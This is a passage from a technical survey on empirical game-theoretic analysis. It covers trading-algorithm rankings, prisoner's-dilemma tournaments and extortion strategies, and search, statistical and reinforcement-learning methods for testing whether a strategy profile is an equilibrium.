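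Most lists of candidate strategies also give each participant only one identity, which leaves out strategies that use several. A bidder with several accounts may profit from false-name bids, and a tournament entrant with several programs can have them help one another, as a team from Southampton did in 2004.

### The Adaptive-Aggressive trader

Vytelingum introduced AA in 2006. An AA trader estimates the market's equilibrium price from recent trades. If its limit price makes a profitable trade at that price unlikely, it accepts a smaller profit margin; otherwise it holds out for a larger one. AA was the latest in a series of algorithms to be considered the best published strategy. ZIP, from 1997, raises or lowers its profit margin in response to quotes and trades. GDX uses past activity to estimate how likely the market is to accept each price, and plans ahead. Vytelingum and colleagues ran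 about 25,000 market sessions, in which AA narrowly beat both. In 2011 De Luca and Cliff reported that AA also beat human traders.

These researchers chose which rivals to test against, mostly other learning algorithms, and took their test markets from earlier work. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith published experiments, run by hand with human volunteers, in which all traders received their instructions to buy or sell at the same moment and the equilibrium price either stayed fixed or jumped occasionally. Later researchers kept this design largely to compare results, and Cliff argues that AA had become fitted to it. AA estimates the equilibrium price with a moving average of past prices, which works well when the equilibrium is stable but lags when it drifts.

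Vach raised the first doubts in a 2015 master's thesis that varied the proportions of AA, GDX and ZIP. Of the 25 mixtures in which they competed, AA did best in only 10, GDX in 14 and ZIP in one. Cliff then tested a lightly modified AA against ZIP, Shaver and ZIC, which quotes random prices within its limit. With 12 traders on each side of the market, there are 455 ways to divide them among four strategies. Cliff ran 100 sessions of each, then did the same for other market sizes, for a total of more than 3.4 million sessions.

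In 546,000 sessions of Smith's kind, the four strategies earned about the same, so AA was no better than random pricing. In another 1,716,000 sessions, the equilibrium price followed the movements of a real asset over one day, such as IBM shares, copper or crude oil. AA came third, significantly behind Shaver and ZIP. But Cliff also changed the traders' limits. In the Smith-style markets, they were spread between \$0.10 and \$1.90. In the others, all buyers had the same limit at any moment, and all sellers had one ten cents lower. So the comparison doesn't show how much of AA's decline came from the moving price.

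Cliff left out GDX, reasoning that it had beaten ZIP, so an algorithm that couldn't beat ZIP presumably couldn't beat GDX either. This relied on the published ranking, which was itself in doubt. Snashall and Cliff tested GDX in more than a million further sessions. They found that GDX, though older than AA, could beat it even in markets based on Vytelingum's own, so realistic prices were not needed to displace AA from first place. The table gives their results for the simplest of these markets, averaged over all mixtures of four strategies. Each score is the percentage of the expected maximum profit that a strategy's traders captured, and it can exceed 100 if they take some of their rivals' share.

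| Fourth strategy | AA | ASAD | GDX | Fourth strategy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP | 99.73 | 70.16 | 98.85 | 70.19 |
| ZIC | 95.14 | 80.27 | 95.82 | 57.64 |

AA comes out ahead when the fourth strategy is ZIP, and GDX when it is ZIC. ASAD is a version of ZIP that also detects sudden price changes. These markets had none, so ASAD and ZIP behaved almost identically, as their scores in the top row confirm. AA is arguably also an extension of ZIP, so Snashall and Cliff describe the first line-up as GDX against three variants of ZIP. Averaged over all mixtures, each named strategy makes up a quarter of the traders, so the ZIP family made up three-quarters of the traders in the first line-up and half in the second. AA and GDX differ by less than one point in the table, and Snashall and Cliff report significance tests only for more complex markets, where GDX led by about four points in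 either line-up.

Near-duplicates distort a ranking more than they distort an equilibrium. If an analyst adds an exact copy of ZIP to a restricted game, players can split their probability between the two copies without changing anyone's payoff. But near-duplicates can make the analyst overconfident, because checking an equilibrium against ten variants of the same idea is closer to one test than to ten.

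A ranking also doesn't show whether a trader would gain by switching strategies. In one of Vach's markets, where one trader in six used ZIP and the rest used AA, ZIP had an efficiency of 99.5 percent and AA 88.5 percent. This gap doesn't establish that switching to ZIP is profitable when everyone else uses AA. Regret compares the ZIP trader's profit with what the same trader would have earned using AA. The AA traders' profits may not equal that amount, because the ZIP trader's presence may have affected them. The IBM researchers who developed GDX had a suitable test, which replaces one trader in a market where everyone uses the same strategy and leaves the rest unchanged.

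### The prisoner's dilemma

The trading algorithms are complicated and few people had studied them, whereas the repeated prisoner's dilemma has two moves and researchers have studied it for decades. In the usual version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs for a tournament. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. It also won a second, larger tournament, whose entrants knew the results of the first. Axelrod noticed that a more forgiving rule, tit for two tats, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. In the second it finished 24th, because some of the new programs exploited its leniency. The code for the second tournament's 63 strategies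 survives, and *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) describes how researchers got it running again.

Much later work depends on the list of strategies in the same way. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, complain that typical results rest on a few "somewhat arbitrarily selected" opponents. They ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all the conditions they tried.

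In 2004 researchers held an anniversary tournament of the iterated prisoner's dilemma that attracted 223 entries. A team from the University of Southampton submitted about 60 programs, which opened with a prearranged sequence of moves to recognise one another. When two of them met, the sacrificial one then cooperated throughout while the other defected and collected 5 points per round. The sacrificial programs defected against other teams' programs. Southampton took the top three places, and many of its other programs finished near the bottom. An analyst who judged candidates one at a time would have dropped the sacrificial programs for their low scores.

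The next surprise needed no accomplices and only one round of memory. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent*, considered a player X who cooperates with probability $p_{CC}$, $p_{CD}$, $p_{DC}$ or $p_{DD}$, depending on the last round's outcome, with X's own move written first. Let $v$ be the long-run frequencies of the four outcomes. Over a long game, the average probability that X cooperates in the next round must equal the frequency with which X cooperates, $v_{CC}+v_{CD}$. Therefore, whatever the opponent does,

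$$v\cdot\tilde p=0,\qquad \tilde p=(p_{CC}-1,\;p_{CD}-1,\;p_{DC},\;p_{DD}).$$

Now let $S_X$ and $S_Y$ list the two players' payoffs in the four outcomes, and let $P$ be the payoff from mutual defection. If X chooses the probabilities so that $\tilde p$ is a multiple of $(S_X-P)-\chi(S_Y-P)$, the equation above forces the average payoffs to satisfy

$$s_X-P=\chi\,(s_Y-P).$$

X's gain over mutual defection is then always $\chi$ times the opponent's. Press and Dyson called such strategies *zero-determinant*, after a step in their proof, and those with $\chi>1$ *extortionate*. With the usual payoffs and $\chi=3$, X can use the probabilities $11/13$, $1/2$, $7/26$ and $0$. Akin (2012) notes in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that the opponent's best reply to extortion is always to cooperate, which gives the extortioner a higher payoff than mutual cooperation would. In this example, the opponent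 gets 1.91 per round and the extortioner 3.73. Tit for tat is also zero-determinant, with $\chi=1$. Anyone could have submitted the extortionate strategy to Axelrod, since it takes only four numbers to specify.

Extortion is less successful when everyone can adopt it. Two extortioners end up in permanent mutual defection and earn 1 each per round. A player who always cooperates earns 1.91 against an extortioner, so either extortioner would gain 0.91 per round by switching to always cooperating. Adami and Hintze (2013), in *Evolutionary Instability of Zero-Determinant Strategies Demonstrates That Winning Is Not Everything*, found that extortioners don't last in evolving populations. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From Extortion to Generosity*, found that evolution in large populations favours generous zero-determinant strategies, which bear the larger share of the loss when cooperation breaks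 down.

Longer lists of strategies have since changed the results again. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, simulated evolution between all pairs of 164 strategies, including zero-determinant ones. Strategies with long memories beat many that do well in ordinary two-player matches. The researchers also trained new strategies for this setting, and those best at resisting invaders had developed a handshake like Southampton's without being programmed to.

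### When a short list is a prediction

A short list of strategies is easier to defend if its purpose is to describe what participants do. Suppose every bidder in a market uses one of three commercial bidding programs. An equilibrium among those programs then predicts how those bidders will behave, and a better fourth program is irrelevant until somebody writes it. Wellman and colleagues make this point about their simple bidding rules, which they consider directly relevant wherever real bidders behave that way.

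The defence needs evidence about the participants, which is hard to get in financial markets because firms hide their algorithms. The prediction also assumes that participants choose well among the listed strategies, and people may not. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) discusses an earlier laboratory experiment in which people cooperated only half as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones, although cooperating was their best reply to both. Generosity was therefore more profitable. The 2015 paper suggests that those subjects may have had too little opportunity to learn, and in its own experiment extortion outperformed generosity.

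Kiekintveld offers a more modest defence, which doesn't depend on describing anyone. In a restricted equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to another candidate strategy, so it is more likely to be an equilibrium of the full game than an untested profile is. This is especially plausible when the candidates are serious tournament entries, which are much better than most possible strategies. But being likelier than an untested profile is a low standard when there are so many possible deviations. Kiekintveld calculates that on a quiet day in the supply-chain game, a manufacturer can answer its customers' requests with more than $10^{300}$ different sets of bids.

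Even an accurate description of the participants can go out of date quickly. The equilibrium of the 2005 supply-chain agents was a reasonable forecast of how players would choose among those agents. But its regret in the full game was at least 5.3 million dollars, measured using programs that appeared within a year.

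## Searching a family of strategies for a profitable deviation

An analyst doesn't have to wait for somebody else to publish a better program, because a computer can search for one. The search usually covers a *family* of strategies that differ only in the values of some parameters. "Offer a fixed fraction of your value" is a family with one parameter, and a neural network of a fixed design is a family whose parameters are the network's weights. Write $\theta$ for the parameters and $s_\theta$ for the strategy they produce. If everyone else keeps to the profile $\sigma$, player $i$ gains

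$$g(\theta)=u_i(s_\theta,\sigma_{-i})-u_i(\sigma)$$

by switching to $s_\theta$. The other players' strategies stay the same throughout, so the analyst only has to find out whether $g$ is above zero anywhere, and how high it goes. There is no formula for $g$, only noisy estimates at whichever settings the analyst simulates. Computer scientists call this kind of problem *black-box optimisation*. The procedure is:

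1. Fix the other players' strategies.
2. Propose a setting of the parameters.
3. Simulate the game many times at that setting and average the player's payoff.
4. Use the results so far to propose another setting, and repeat until the simulation budget runs out.
5. Take the best setting and measure its gain again on fresh runs.

In the painting auction with rivals at 40 percent, any search that tries a fraction between 0.40 and about 0.62 will find a profitable deviation. Harder games require a better way to choose which setting to try next, and the methods below differ mainly in how they choose it.

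### Why the best result needs fresh runs

Suppose an analyst tests 20 deviations that have no true gain, and measures each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard error is 1. The measured gains average zero, but the largest of the 20 is about 1.9 on average. The chance that at least one passes a one-sided significance test at the 5 percent level is 64 percent. Testing more deviations makes this worse. With 300, the largest measured gain averages about 2.9. If the analyst measures the winner again on fresh runs, its expected measured gain is zero, because the errors that made it look best in the first runs don't carry over.

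Li and Wellman (2021), in *Evolution Strategies for Approximate Solution of Bayesian Games*, reduced this bias in two stages. They estimated the gain from each deviation using 5,000 simulated auctions, then estimated the ten best again using 50,000 each and took the largest new estimate. If the standard error was 1 in the first stage, it was about 0.32 in the second, so the best of ten deviations with no true gain would still appear to gain about 0.5. A fresh batch of runs for the winner alone would remove the remaining bias. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026), a study of traders who must each sell off a large holding, similarly retests a deviation found by reinforcement learning. After training, the researchers froze the learner's parameters and tested it for 500 episodes against an opponent whose trades were fixed.

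Another approach puts a confidence bound on the regret itself. Wiedenbeck, Cassell and Wellman (2014), in *Bootstrap Statistics for Empirical Games*, resample the recorded payoffs at random to build many artificial payoff tables, compute the profile's regret in each, and report the 95th percentile. Each artificial regret is a maximum over the deviations, so the method accounts for how many there are. In their test games, the true regret fell below the bound between 92 and 99.7 percent of the time. The bound still covers only deviations already in the table.

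### Random search

The simplest method is to draw settings independently from some distribution and test each one. If a share $p$ of the distribution is profitable, the chance that $n$ draws all miss is $(1-p)^n$. With 300 draws, this chance is 5 percent when $p$ is about 0.01. So if 300 draws find no profitable deviation, the analyst can say with 95 percent confidence that such deviations make up less than about 1 percent of the distribution. For $n$ draws, the limit is roughly $3/n$. This assumes the analyst runs enough simulations per draw to recognise a gain.

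Random search makes no assumptions about the shape of the payoff function, so jumps and multiple peaks don't matter. A failed random search is also unusually easy to interpret. The same calculation doesn't apply to the methods below, because their draws depend on earlier results.

But the calculation only puts an upper limit on how common profitable deviations are, and regret depends on how profitable the best one is. Suppose a strategy has ten parameters and is profitable only if each of them falls in the right fifth of its range. Such settings make up about one ten-millionth of the space, so 300 random draws would miss them all 99.997 percent of the time, even if those settings doubled the player's payoff. A 95 percent chance of hitting one would require about 30 million draws.

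The 1 percent is also relative to the distribution the analyst chose. In the painting auction, 20 fractions drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would almost certainly include a profitable one, but none drawn between 0 and 0.4 would be profitable.

### Simulated annealing

If good settings tend to lie near other good settings, a search can do better by looking near the good ones it has already found. A search that accepts only improvements can get stuck at a setting that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall. *Simulated annealing* can escape because it sometimes accepts a worse setting. It always moves to a proposed setting that measures better than the current one, and it moves to one that measures worse by an amount $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/t}$, where $t$ is a "temperature" that falls during the search. A move that loses 1 has a 61 percent chance of acceptance at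 a temperature of 2, but less than 1 percent at 0.2.

Vorobeychik and Wellman (2008), in *Stochastic Search Methods for Nash Equilibrium Approximation in Simulation-Based Games*, applied this to best responses and gave conditions under which the search converges to the highest payoff in the family:

- The set of parameter settings is closed and bounded, and the payoff is continuous.
- The search can reach the neighbourhood of any setting from any other.
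- The temperature falls to zero.
- The error in the payoff estimates shrinks faster than the temperature.

The last condition requires many simulation runs. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of runs, so every halving of the temperature eventually requires more than four times as many runs per setting. The continuity condition rules out payoff jumps like those in an auction where a rival always bids exactly 20. The theorem also applies only to an endless search, so it doesn't bound how far an analyst who stops after an hour might be from the best response.

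Vorobeychik and Wellman tested the annealing method on three types of sealed-bid auction with two or five bidders. It searched bidding rules of the form $\alpha v+\beta$, where $v$ is the bidder's value, while the rivals bid a randomly chosen fraction of their own values. Each search ran for 150 iterations, with 5,000 payoff samples per iteration, and took less than four seconds. They compared annealing with a method that estimates the slope of the payoff function and climbs it. Annealing was usually better, and in two-bidder auctions with a minimum price it was sometimes more than ten times closer to the best response. They suggest that the climbing method used much of its budget estimating slopes, and that these problems suited a global search better than a local one.

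These searches had only two parameters. For harder games, Vorobeychik and Wellman expect that analysts will have to design small families of strategies by hand, so a search could again miss a profitable deviation because the analyst did not think of it.

Another way to deal with several peaks, which takes less computation, is to run a local search from many random starting points. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015), which models several organisations protecting targets from an attacker, reports that restarts made a simple best-response search highly effective at finding approximate equilibria. The starting point can also matter when the strategies are trained programs. *Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information* (2026) studies market makers, traders that continually quote prices at which they will buy and sell. Retraining an uninformed market maker from its own weights against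 frozen rivals brought no gain, as the average change was between −6.2 and +4.7 per episode. But a different entrant, fine-tuned against frozen rivals, earned 12 to 25 more per episode than the uninformed market maker it replaced, so the retraining had missed a better strategy.

### Genetic search

A *genetic algorithm* keeps a population of settings. In each generation, it scores them, favours the high scorers as parents, combines parts of each pair of parents into new settings, and occasionally changes a part at random. It doesn't use slopes, so jumps in the payoff are not a particular problem, and a varied population can explore several peaks at once.

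Wellman and colleagues credit *A Novel Method for Automatic Strategy Acquisition in N-player Non-zero-sum Games* (Phelps, Marcinkiewicz and Parsons, 2006) with the first automated generation of strategies for an empirical game. The game was a market with 12 traders, in which all trades take place together at one price. The initial list had three strategies: quoting one's true value, a learning rule called Roth-Erev, and GD, an ancestor of the GDX algorithm. Phelps and colleagues encoded new strategies as strings of 50 bits. Two bits specified which of four learning rules the trader used, and the others set parameters, such as how many profit margins it would consider.

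They modelled a population of traders who gradually switch to whatever earns more than average, and scored each new strategy by how many starting mixtures led the population to adopt it, rather than by its profit against a fixed profile. In a later journal article, *A Novel Method for Strategy Acquisition*, Phelps, McBurney and Parsons defend this choice by arguing that in many economic settings it matters more whether participants are likely to adopt a strategy than whether it does well against any opponent. But the strategy with the highest score isn't necessarily the most profitable deviation from a given equilibrium, so the search doesn't measure regret.

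The search ran for 32 generations with a population of 100 and took about 1,800 hours of processor time. With the initial list of strategies, 94 percent of starting mixtures had led to a market where everyone used GD. After Phelps and colleagues added the winning strategy, 97 percent led to a mixture of about two-thirds the new strategy and one-third truthful quotes, and the other 3 percent led to GD.

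Phelps and colleagues checked this with 10,000 games for each entry in the payoff table, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Traders whose values are close to the market price can sometimes shift the price in their favour by misstating their values slightly, and the winning strategy used a few small margins that suited this. They think it worked so well because of how their simulator drew the traders' values, and early checks suggested that its success was very sensitive to those settings. Running the same simulator again can't reveal this problem. The strategy was missing from the simulated game, but an analyst may learn little about real markets from its success.

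The search also scored at most 3,200 of the roughly $10^{15}$ possible 50-bit strings. The mutation rate was one in 10,000. If that was the rate per bit, as is usual, there was about one mutation every two generations, and the rest of the search recombined the initial 100 strings. Recombination works best when each piece of a string is useful on its own. Here, some of the bits had different meanings under different learning rules, so a good piece from one parent could be useless in the child.

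### Evolution strategies and neural networks

Li and Wellman used *natural evolution strategies*, a method that can handle far more parameters. It perturbs all the parameters at once in a random direction $\varepsilon_j$, simulates a small step $\nu$ forwards and backwards along it, and compares the two payoffs. After $J$ such directions, it moves the parameters by

$$\frac{\alpha}{2\nu J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big[F(\theta+\nu\varepsilon_j)-F(\theta-\nu\varepsilon_j)\big]\,\varepsilon_j,$$

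where $F$ is the simulated payoff and $\alpha$ sets the size of the move. Directions that raised the payoff pull the parameters towards them, in proportion to how much they raised it.

On average, this climbs a smoothed version of the payoff function, in which each setting gets the average payoff of the settings around it. Smoothing makes the method suitable for auctions. In the earlier example, where a good is worth 60 to you and a rival always bids 20, there is no slope to follow at a bid of 19, because slightly higher and lower bids lose too. If the perturbations have a standard deviation of 1, about one in six of the bids tried around 19 will win, so the smoothed payoff slopes upward there. Smoothing also makes the search less accurate. The smoothed payoff peaks at a bid of about 22.4, when anything just over 20 would have won, so the search ends up bidding over 2 more than necessary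 unless it reduces the perturbations as it goes.

Li and Wellman represented each bidding strategy as a small neural network. They first tested the method on games with known solutions. It recovered the standard equilibria of first-, second- and third-price auctions, but not those of all-pay auctions, in which losers also pay their bids. They then applied it to two kinds of simultaneous auction that nobody has solved. In the *scheduling* auctions, each bidder needs a certain number of time slots and gets nothing from fewer. In the *identical-goods* auctions, each extra unit is worth less than the one before.

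They computed candidate equilibria in four ways and measured each one's regret against all the networks from all their runs. For the games with five bidders and five goods, they also tried a strong hand-crafted strategy from earlier research, which predicts prices and works out the best set of bids. The table shows how much a bidder could gain by switching to the best network or to the hand-crafted strategy.

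| Candidate equilibrium | Scheduling: best network | Scheduling: hand-crafted | Identical goods: best network | Identical goods: hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest best response | 19.1 | 0.0 | 49.7 | 0.45 |
| Direct minimisation of regret | 3.51 | 3.46 | 7.62 | 3.05 |
| Equal mixture of networks | 3.47 | 0.74 | 28.9 | 0.0 |
| Equilibrium mixture of networks | 2.51 | 1.71 | 26.0 | 0.0 |

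The best network gained more than the hand-crafted strategy in every comparison. An analyst who tested the equal mixture in the identical-goods auction with only the hand-crafted strategy would have found no regret, although a network could gain 28.9. These results are good evidence that the search adds something to expert design, but weaker evidence that it found the best responses, because all the networks came from the same optimiser. Li and Wellman say that the optimiser may not reach the true optimum, and they pooled the networks from every run to try to reduce the resulting bias.

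The method is still a local search, and it tests few directions per step. Li and Wellman's formula gives about 22 directions for a network with 1,000 weights, and even so, each step needs about 220,000 simulated auctions. Because such searches take so much computation, *Nash Equilibrium Individualized Treatment Regimes under Network Interference* (2026), which designs treatment rules for people whose treatments affect one another, first uses a less demanding best-response procedure to find a good starting point.

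### Bayesian optimisation

Running hundreds of thousands of simulations is infeasible when each one takes hours. *Bayesian optimisation* is designed to work with a few dozen. It fits a statistical model to the payoffs simulated so far and uses the model to choose the next setting. The usual model is a *Gaussian process*, which gives a predicted payoff and a measure of uncertainty for every untested setting. This relies on the assumption that nearby settings have similar payoffs, so the uncertainty is small near tested settings and grows with distance from them.

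Picheny, Binois and Habbal (2016), in *A Bayesian optimization approach to find Nash equilibria*, used such models to search a grid of strategies. Al-Dujaili, Hemberg and O'Reilly (2018), in *Approximating Nash Equilibria for Black-Box Games*, dropped the grid and let the model estimate regret directly, with no separate search for a best response. For each player, they take the model's predicted payoffs across all of the player's own strategies, with the others' fixed, and approximate the highest as

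$$\text{mean}+2.33\times\text{standard deviation}.$$

The estimated regret is the highest predicted payoff from deviating minus the predicted payoff of the current strategy. The program usually simulates the profile with the lowest estimated regret, and occasionally the one where the model's predictions are most uncertain.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues tested their method on four artificial two-player games, using 40 simulations for three of them and 120 for the largest. The grid method did better when the equilibrium lay on its grid and there was no noise. Their method had lower regret when they moved the equilibrium off the grid or added noise to the payoffs. Without noise, a conventional best-response search did worst in all three smaller games. They still recommend the grid method when at most about 25 simulations can be run. At seven hours per run, as in the supply-chain game, even 40 simulations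 would take nearly 12 days of processor time.

These games had smooth payoffs and at most two parameters per player. A model that assumes smoothness will blur a payoff jump, and a few dozen points can't cover a space with many dimensions. The approximation of the highest payoff also fails when profitable deviations are rare. Suppose a player earns 100 from one strategy in every 10,000 and nothing from the rest. The mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 1, so the formula puts the highest payoff at about 2.3 rather than 100, even if the model has predicted every payoff perfectly. Wellman and colleagues describe a later method, by Tay and co-authors, that compares the current strategy with the highest upper confidence limit among the alternatives. This avoids averaging away the peak, but the method can still miss it if the model's upper confidence limit there is too low.

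### Outside the family

Even a search that always finds the best strategy in a family cannot show whether a strategy outside it would do better. Vorobeychik and Wellman faced this limit when they studied an auction of two goods in which bidders could also bid on the pair. They restricted bidders to rules with three parameters, and measured regret fell quickly. But true best responses were too hard to compute, so they could measure regret only against other rules of the same form. The practice is still common. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) looks for best responses among multiples of a bidder's value and describes searching a restricted family as standard for auctions that have no exact solution.

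A language model can propose strategies in words, so the search needs no list of parameters. *Profit is the Red Team* (2026) uses GPT-5.2 to look for profitable ways to treat other AI agents in bargaining, auction, trading and joint-funding games. The search runs for five rounds, keeping up to four proposals and trying three variations of each, so it tests at most 60 strategies. These strategies can differ in ways that no single formula would allow. But it is hard to say what set they come from, so if the search finds no profitable deviation, it is also hard to say what it covered.

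In the painting auction with rivals bidding 40 percent of their values, even a perfect search over fixed fractions gives a payoff of only 17, which is 2 less than the best response would yield. If the bidder can also add a constant, the best rule is to bid about 13 plus a third of one's value, which raises the payoff to about 17.7. Both families fall short because the best response is a bid that rises with value until it reaches 40 and then stays there, and neither family contains such a rule.

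## Testing an equilibrium with held-out and learned strategies

Analysts can also test an equilibrium with strategies from outside the family they searched. They can try *held-out deviations*, which are strategies that weren't used to compute the equilibrium, such as programs by other authors or strategies left over from other runs. Or they can train a new strategy against the equilibrium by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring higher rewards. Either test can refute an equilibrium, but how strongly a passed test supports the equilibrium depends on details that are easy to leave out of a report.

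### Regret against a pool

Kiekintveld's use of 2006 supply-chain agents to test an equilibrium of 2005 agents was a held-out test. When several teams, or several runs of an algorithm, have produced strategies for the same game, an analyst can collect them all in a pool $P$ and compute

$$\epsilon_i^{P}(\sigma)=\max_{t\in P_i}u_i(t,\sigma_{-i})-u_i(\sigma).$$

Like restricted-game regret, pooled regret is only a lower bound on full-game regret, apart from payoff noise, because every strategy in the pool also belongs to the base game. If pooled regret is large, the profile is unstable, but a small value may mean either that the profile is stable or that the pool lacks a profitable deviation.

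A lower bound on regret can rank two profiles in the wrong order, because it often falls short of their true regrets by different amounts. In the painting auction, suppose the only held-out rule is "offer 60 percent of your value". When the rivals offer 30 percent, this rule earns 17.5, the same as offering 30 percent. When the rivals offer 40 percent, it earns 15.6, which is 0.6 more than offering 40 percent. The measured regret is therefore zero for the profile at 30 percent and 0.6 for the profile at 40 percent, but their full-game regrets are 7.6 and 4.

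Wang and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in Leduc poker, a two-player game small enough for a computer to calculate exact best responses. They compared three methods of building a list of strategies, each of which repeatedly trains a new strategy against a mixture of those already on the list. The double-oracle method uses the list's current equilibrium as the mixture, while fictitious play gives every strategy on the list the same weight. The third method, projected replicator dynamics, looks for an equilibrium but keeps every strategy at or above a minimum probability. Wang and colleagues ran each method three times, with 150 strategies per run, which gave them a pool of 1,350 strategies for each player. As the lists grew, they computed each list's equilibrium and measured its regret using both exact best responses and the pool.

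The equilibria from fictitious play had clearly higher regret than those from the other methods when regret was measured with exact best responses, but lower regret when it was measured against the pool. Some profiles with high true regret looked quite stable in the pooled test, even though a pool of 1,350 strategies is large for the field.

Wang and colleagues suggest that fictitious play's strategies are harder for the other methods' strategies to exploit because they are trained against a broad mixture of opponents. The way the pool was assembled may also have contributed. A double-oracle run trains each new strategy against the equilibrium of its current list, so for nearly every double-oracle equilibrium, the pool contains a strategy trained to beat it. Fictitious play trains against an equal mixture of the strategies on its list instead, so no strategy in the pool was trained specifically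 against the equilibria of its lists. A pool assembled this way will therefore tend to reveal more weaknesses in double oracle's equilibria than in fictitious play's.

Wang and colleagues point out that pooled rankings are more trustworthy in games where strategies have a consistent order from weak to strong. An analyst seldom knows in advance whether a game has such an order.

### Training a challenger

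Reinforcement learning trains a strategy against the profile under test. As in a search of one family, the other players' strategies stay fixed, so the remaining player faces a decision problem of repeatedly observing, acting, and receiving a reward.

*Q-learning*, the method in most of the studies below, keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for every situation $s$ and action $a$. The entry estimates how much the player will earn from now on by taking action $a$ and then acting as well as possible. If the player takes $a$, receives a reward $R$ and ends up in situation $s'$, the program updates the entry to

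$$(1-\rho)\,Q(s,a)+\rho\,\big(R+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big).$$

The learning rate $\rho$ determines how far the new experience moves the old estimate, and $\gamma$ determines how much later rewards count. During training, the program usually takes the action with the highest entry but sometimes picks one at random to keep trying alternatives. After training, the strategy always takes the action with the highest entry.

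Wright (2019), in *Stable Profiles in Simulation-Based Games via Reinforcement Learning and Statistics*, says the usual list has 10 to 100 candidate strategies. A Q-learning table with a few hundred situations and a handful of actions can represent more strategies than there are atoms in the universe. If a strategy learned with such a table earns more than the equilibrium payoff on fresh runs, the equilibrium fails the test, and the gain is again a lower bound on its regret in the full game.

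A failure to find such a strategy is harder to interpret, because the learner may have missed one that exists. Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best strategy eventually if the player observes everything relevant about its situation. In most simulated markets, players don't see their rivals' valuations or holdings, so this guarantee doesn't hold.

Nguyen and Wellman (2026), in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, combine a pool of existing strategies with newly trained best responses. They study *offline* learning, where the analyst has only a fixed set of recorded games and no simulator. A profile can then look stable because the records contain nothing about the strategies that players would gain by switching to. Their test case is a bargaining game in which two players with private valuations take turns proposing how to divide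 some items. Each run produces 40 strategies offline. For evaluation, Nguyen and Wellman return to the true game, train a best response to each of the last 20 profiles, and add these responses to the run's strategies. They then simulate all payoffs again, 1,000 times per entry, and measure each profile's regret against the whole pool.

Pooling the trained responses helps when training against one profile goes badly, because a response trained against another may still reveal the first profile's weakness. With 2,000 recorded games of random play, the regret summed over both players averaged 1.66 for Nguyen and Wellman's method and 3.28 for an earlier one. Each figure is the largest of dozens of noisy averages, which can make it slightly too high, though it could also be too low.

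### Learned traders in the double auction

Trained challengers have been used longest in the *continuous double auction*, the usual mechanism of stock exchanges. Buyers and sellers can post offers at any time, and a trade occurs when a new offer matches an existing one. ZIP, GDX and the Adaptive-Aggressive trader were all written for this market.

Julian Schvartzman and Michael Wellman applied Q-learning to the continuous double auction in 2009. Wright (2016) describes their procedure in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*. They computed an equilibrium of the strategies on their list, trained a learner against it, added the learned strategy if it earned more, and computed a new equilibrium. They repeated this until the learner found no improvement. The learned strategies beat established ones, including a mixture of GDX traders, so the earlier equilibrium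 no longer held once they were added. According to the University of Michigan's *Game theory and machine learning offer better bidding strategies*, the researchers described the result as a more stable candidate equilibrium, with stronger strategies than any found before.

Seven years later, Wright used the same tool for a different purpose, to check equilibria that another study had already relied on. In that study, Elaine Wah and Wellman examined how a market maker affects other traders by comparing simulated markets with and without one, with the traders in equilibrium in each case. If a trader could have done much better with some other strategy, there would be little reason to expect real traders to behave as the study assumed.

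The traders in these equilibria follow *zero-intelligence* strategies. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder introduced such traders in 1993 to show that a double auction can achieve nearly all the possible gains from trade even with extremely simple participants. In Wah and Wellman's version, a trader draws the profit it wants at random from a fixed range and offers the corresponding price. If a share is worth 110 to a buyer who draws a profit of 20, the buyer bids 90. Another parameter, $\eta$, lets the trader accept a smaller profit if it can trade immediately. With $\eta=0.5$, this buyer would accept a profit of 10, so it would immediately buy from anyone already asking 100 or less.

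The list had 13 strategies of this form for the 25 ordinary traders and up to seven for the market maker. Ordinary traders arrive at random times, and each time a coin flip determines whether the trader may buy or sell. Wright chose one equilibrium from each of three markets and replaced one ordinary trader with a learner.

The learner observed the profit from buying immediately at the best available price, the profit from selling immediately, and the time remaining. Wright divided the possible observations into 324 cells. In each cell, the learner could demand one of five profits or place no order. Even if it had to make the same choice as buyer and as seller, it would have more than $10^{250}$ strategies. Even with this many strategies, the learner could not play any of the original 13, because they draw their demands from continuous ranges.

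Wright trained two kinds of learner at least ten times each, for up to 100,000 simulated sessions. The table gives results for Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning whose action values account for continued experimentation. The margins are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Market | Average arrivals per trader | Equilibrium payoff | Random choice among the learner's actions | Learner bound by the coin flip | Learner free to buy or sell |
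|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, quiet | 0.5 | 63.74 | 56.27 | 64.59 ± 2.6 | 116.30 |
| Short, busy | 5 | 426.65 | 381.70 | 422.05 ± 20 | 561.23 |
| Long, quiet | 2 | 231.88 | 217.52 | 239.94 ± 12 | 385.13 |

When the learner had to follow the coin flip like everyone else, its payoff was within the margin of error of the equilibrium payoff in all three markets. Q-learning gave nearly the same figures. Individual training runs often produced strategies that seemed to beat the equilibrium, but the advantage disappeared when Wright simulated them again, as expected from the selection bias described earlier.

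When the learner could choose whether to buy or sell, it did far better. In the short, quiet market, a trader who arrives at all will probably arrive only once, and often only one side offers a good trade. The coin flip assigns the wrong side half the time, so a trader who can pick the side earns nearly twice as much.

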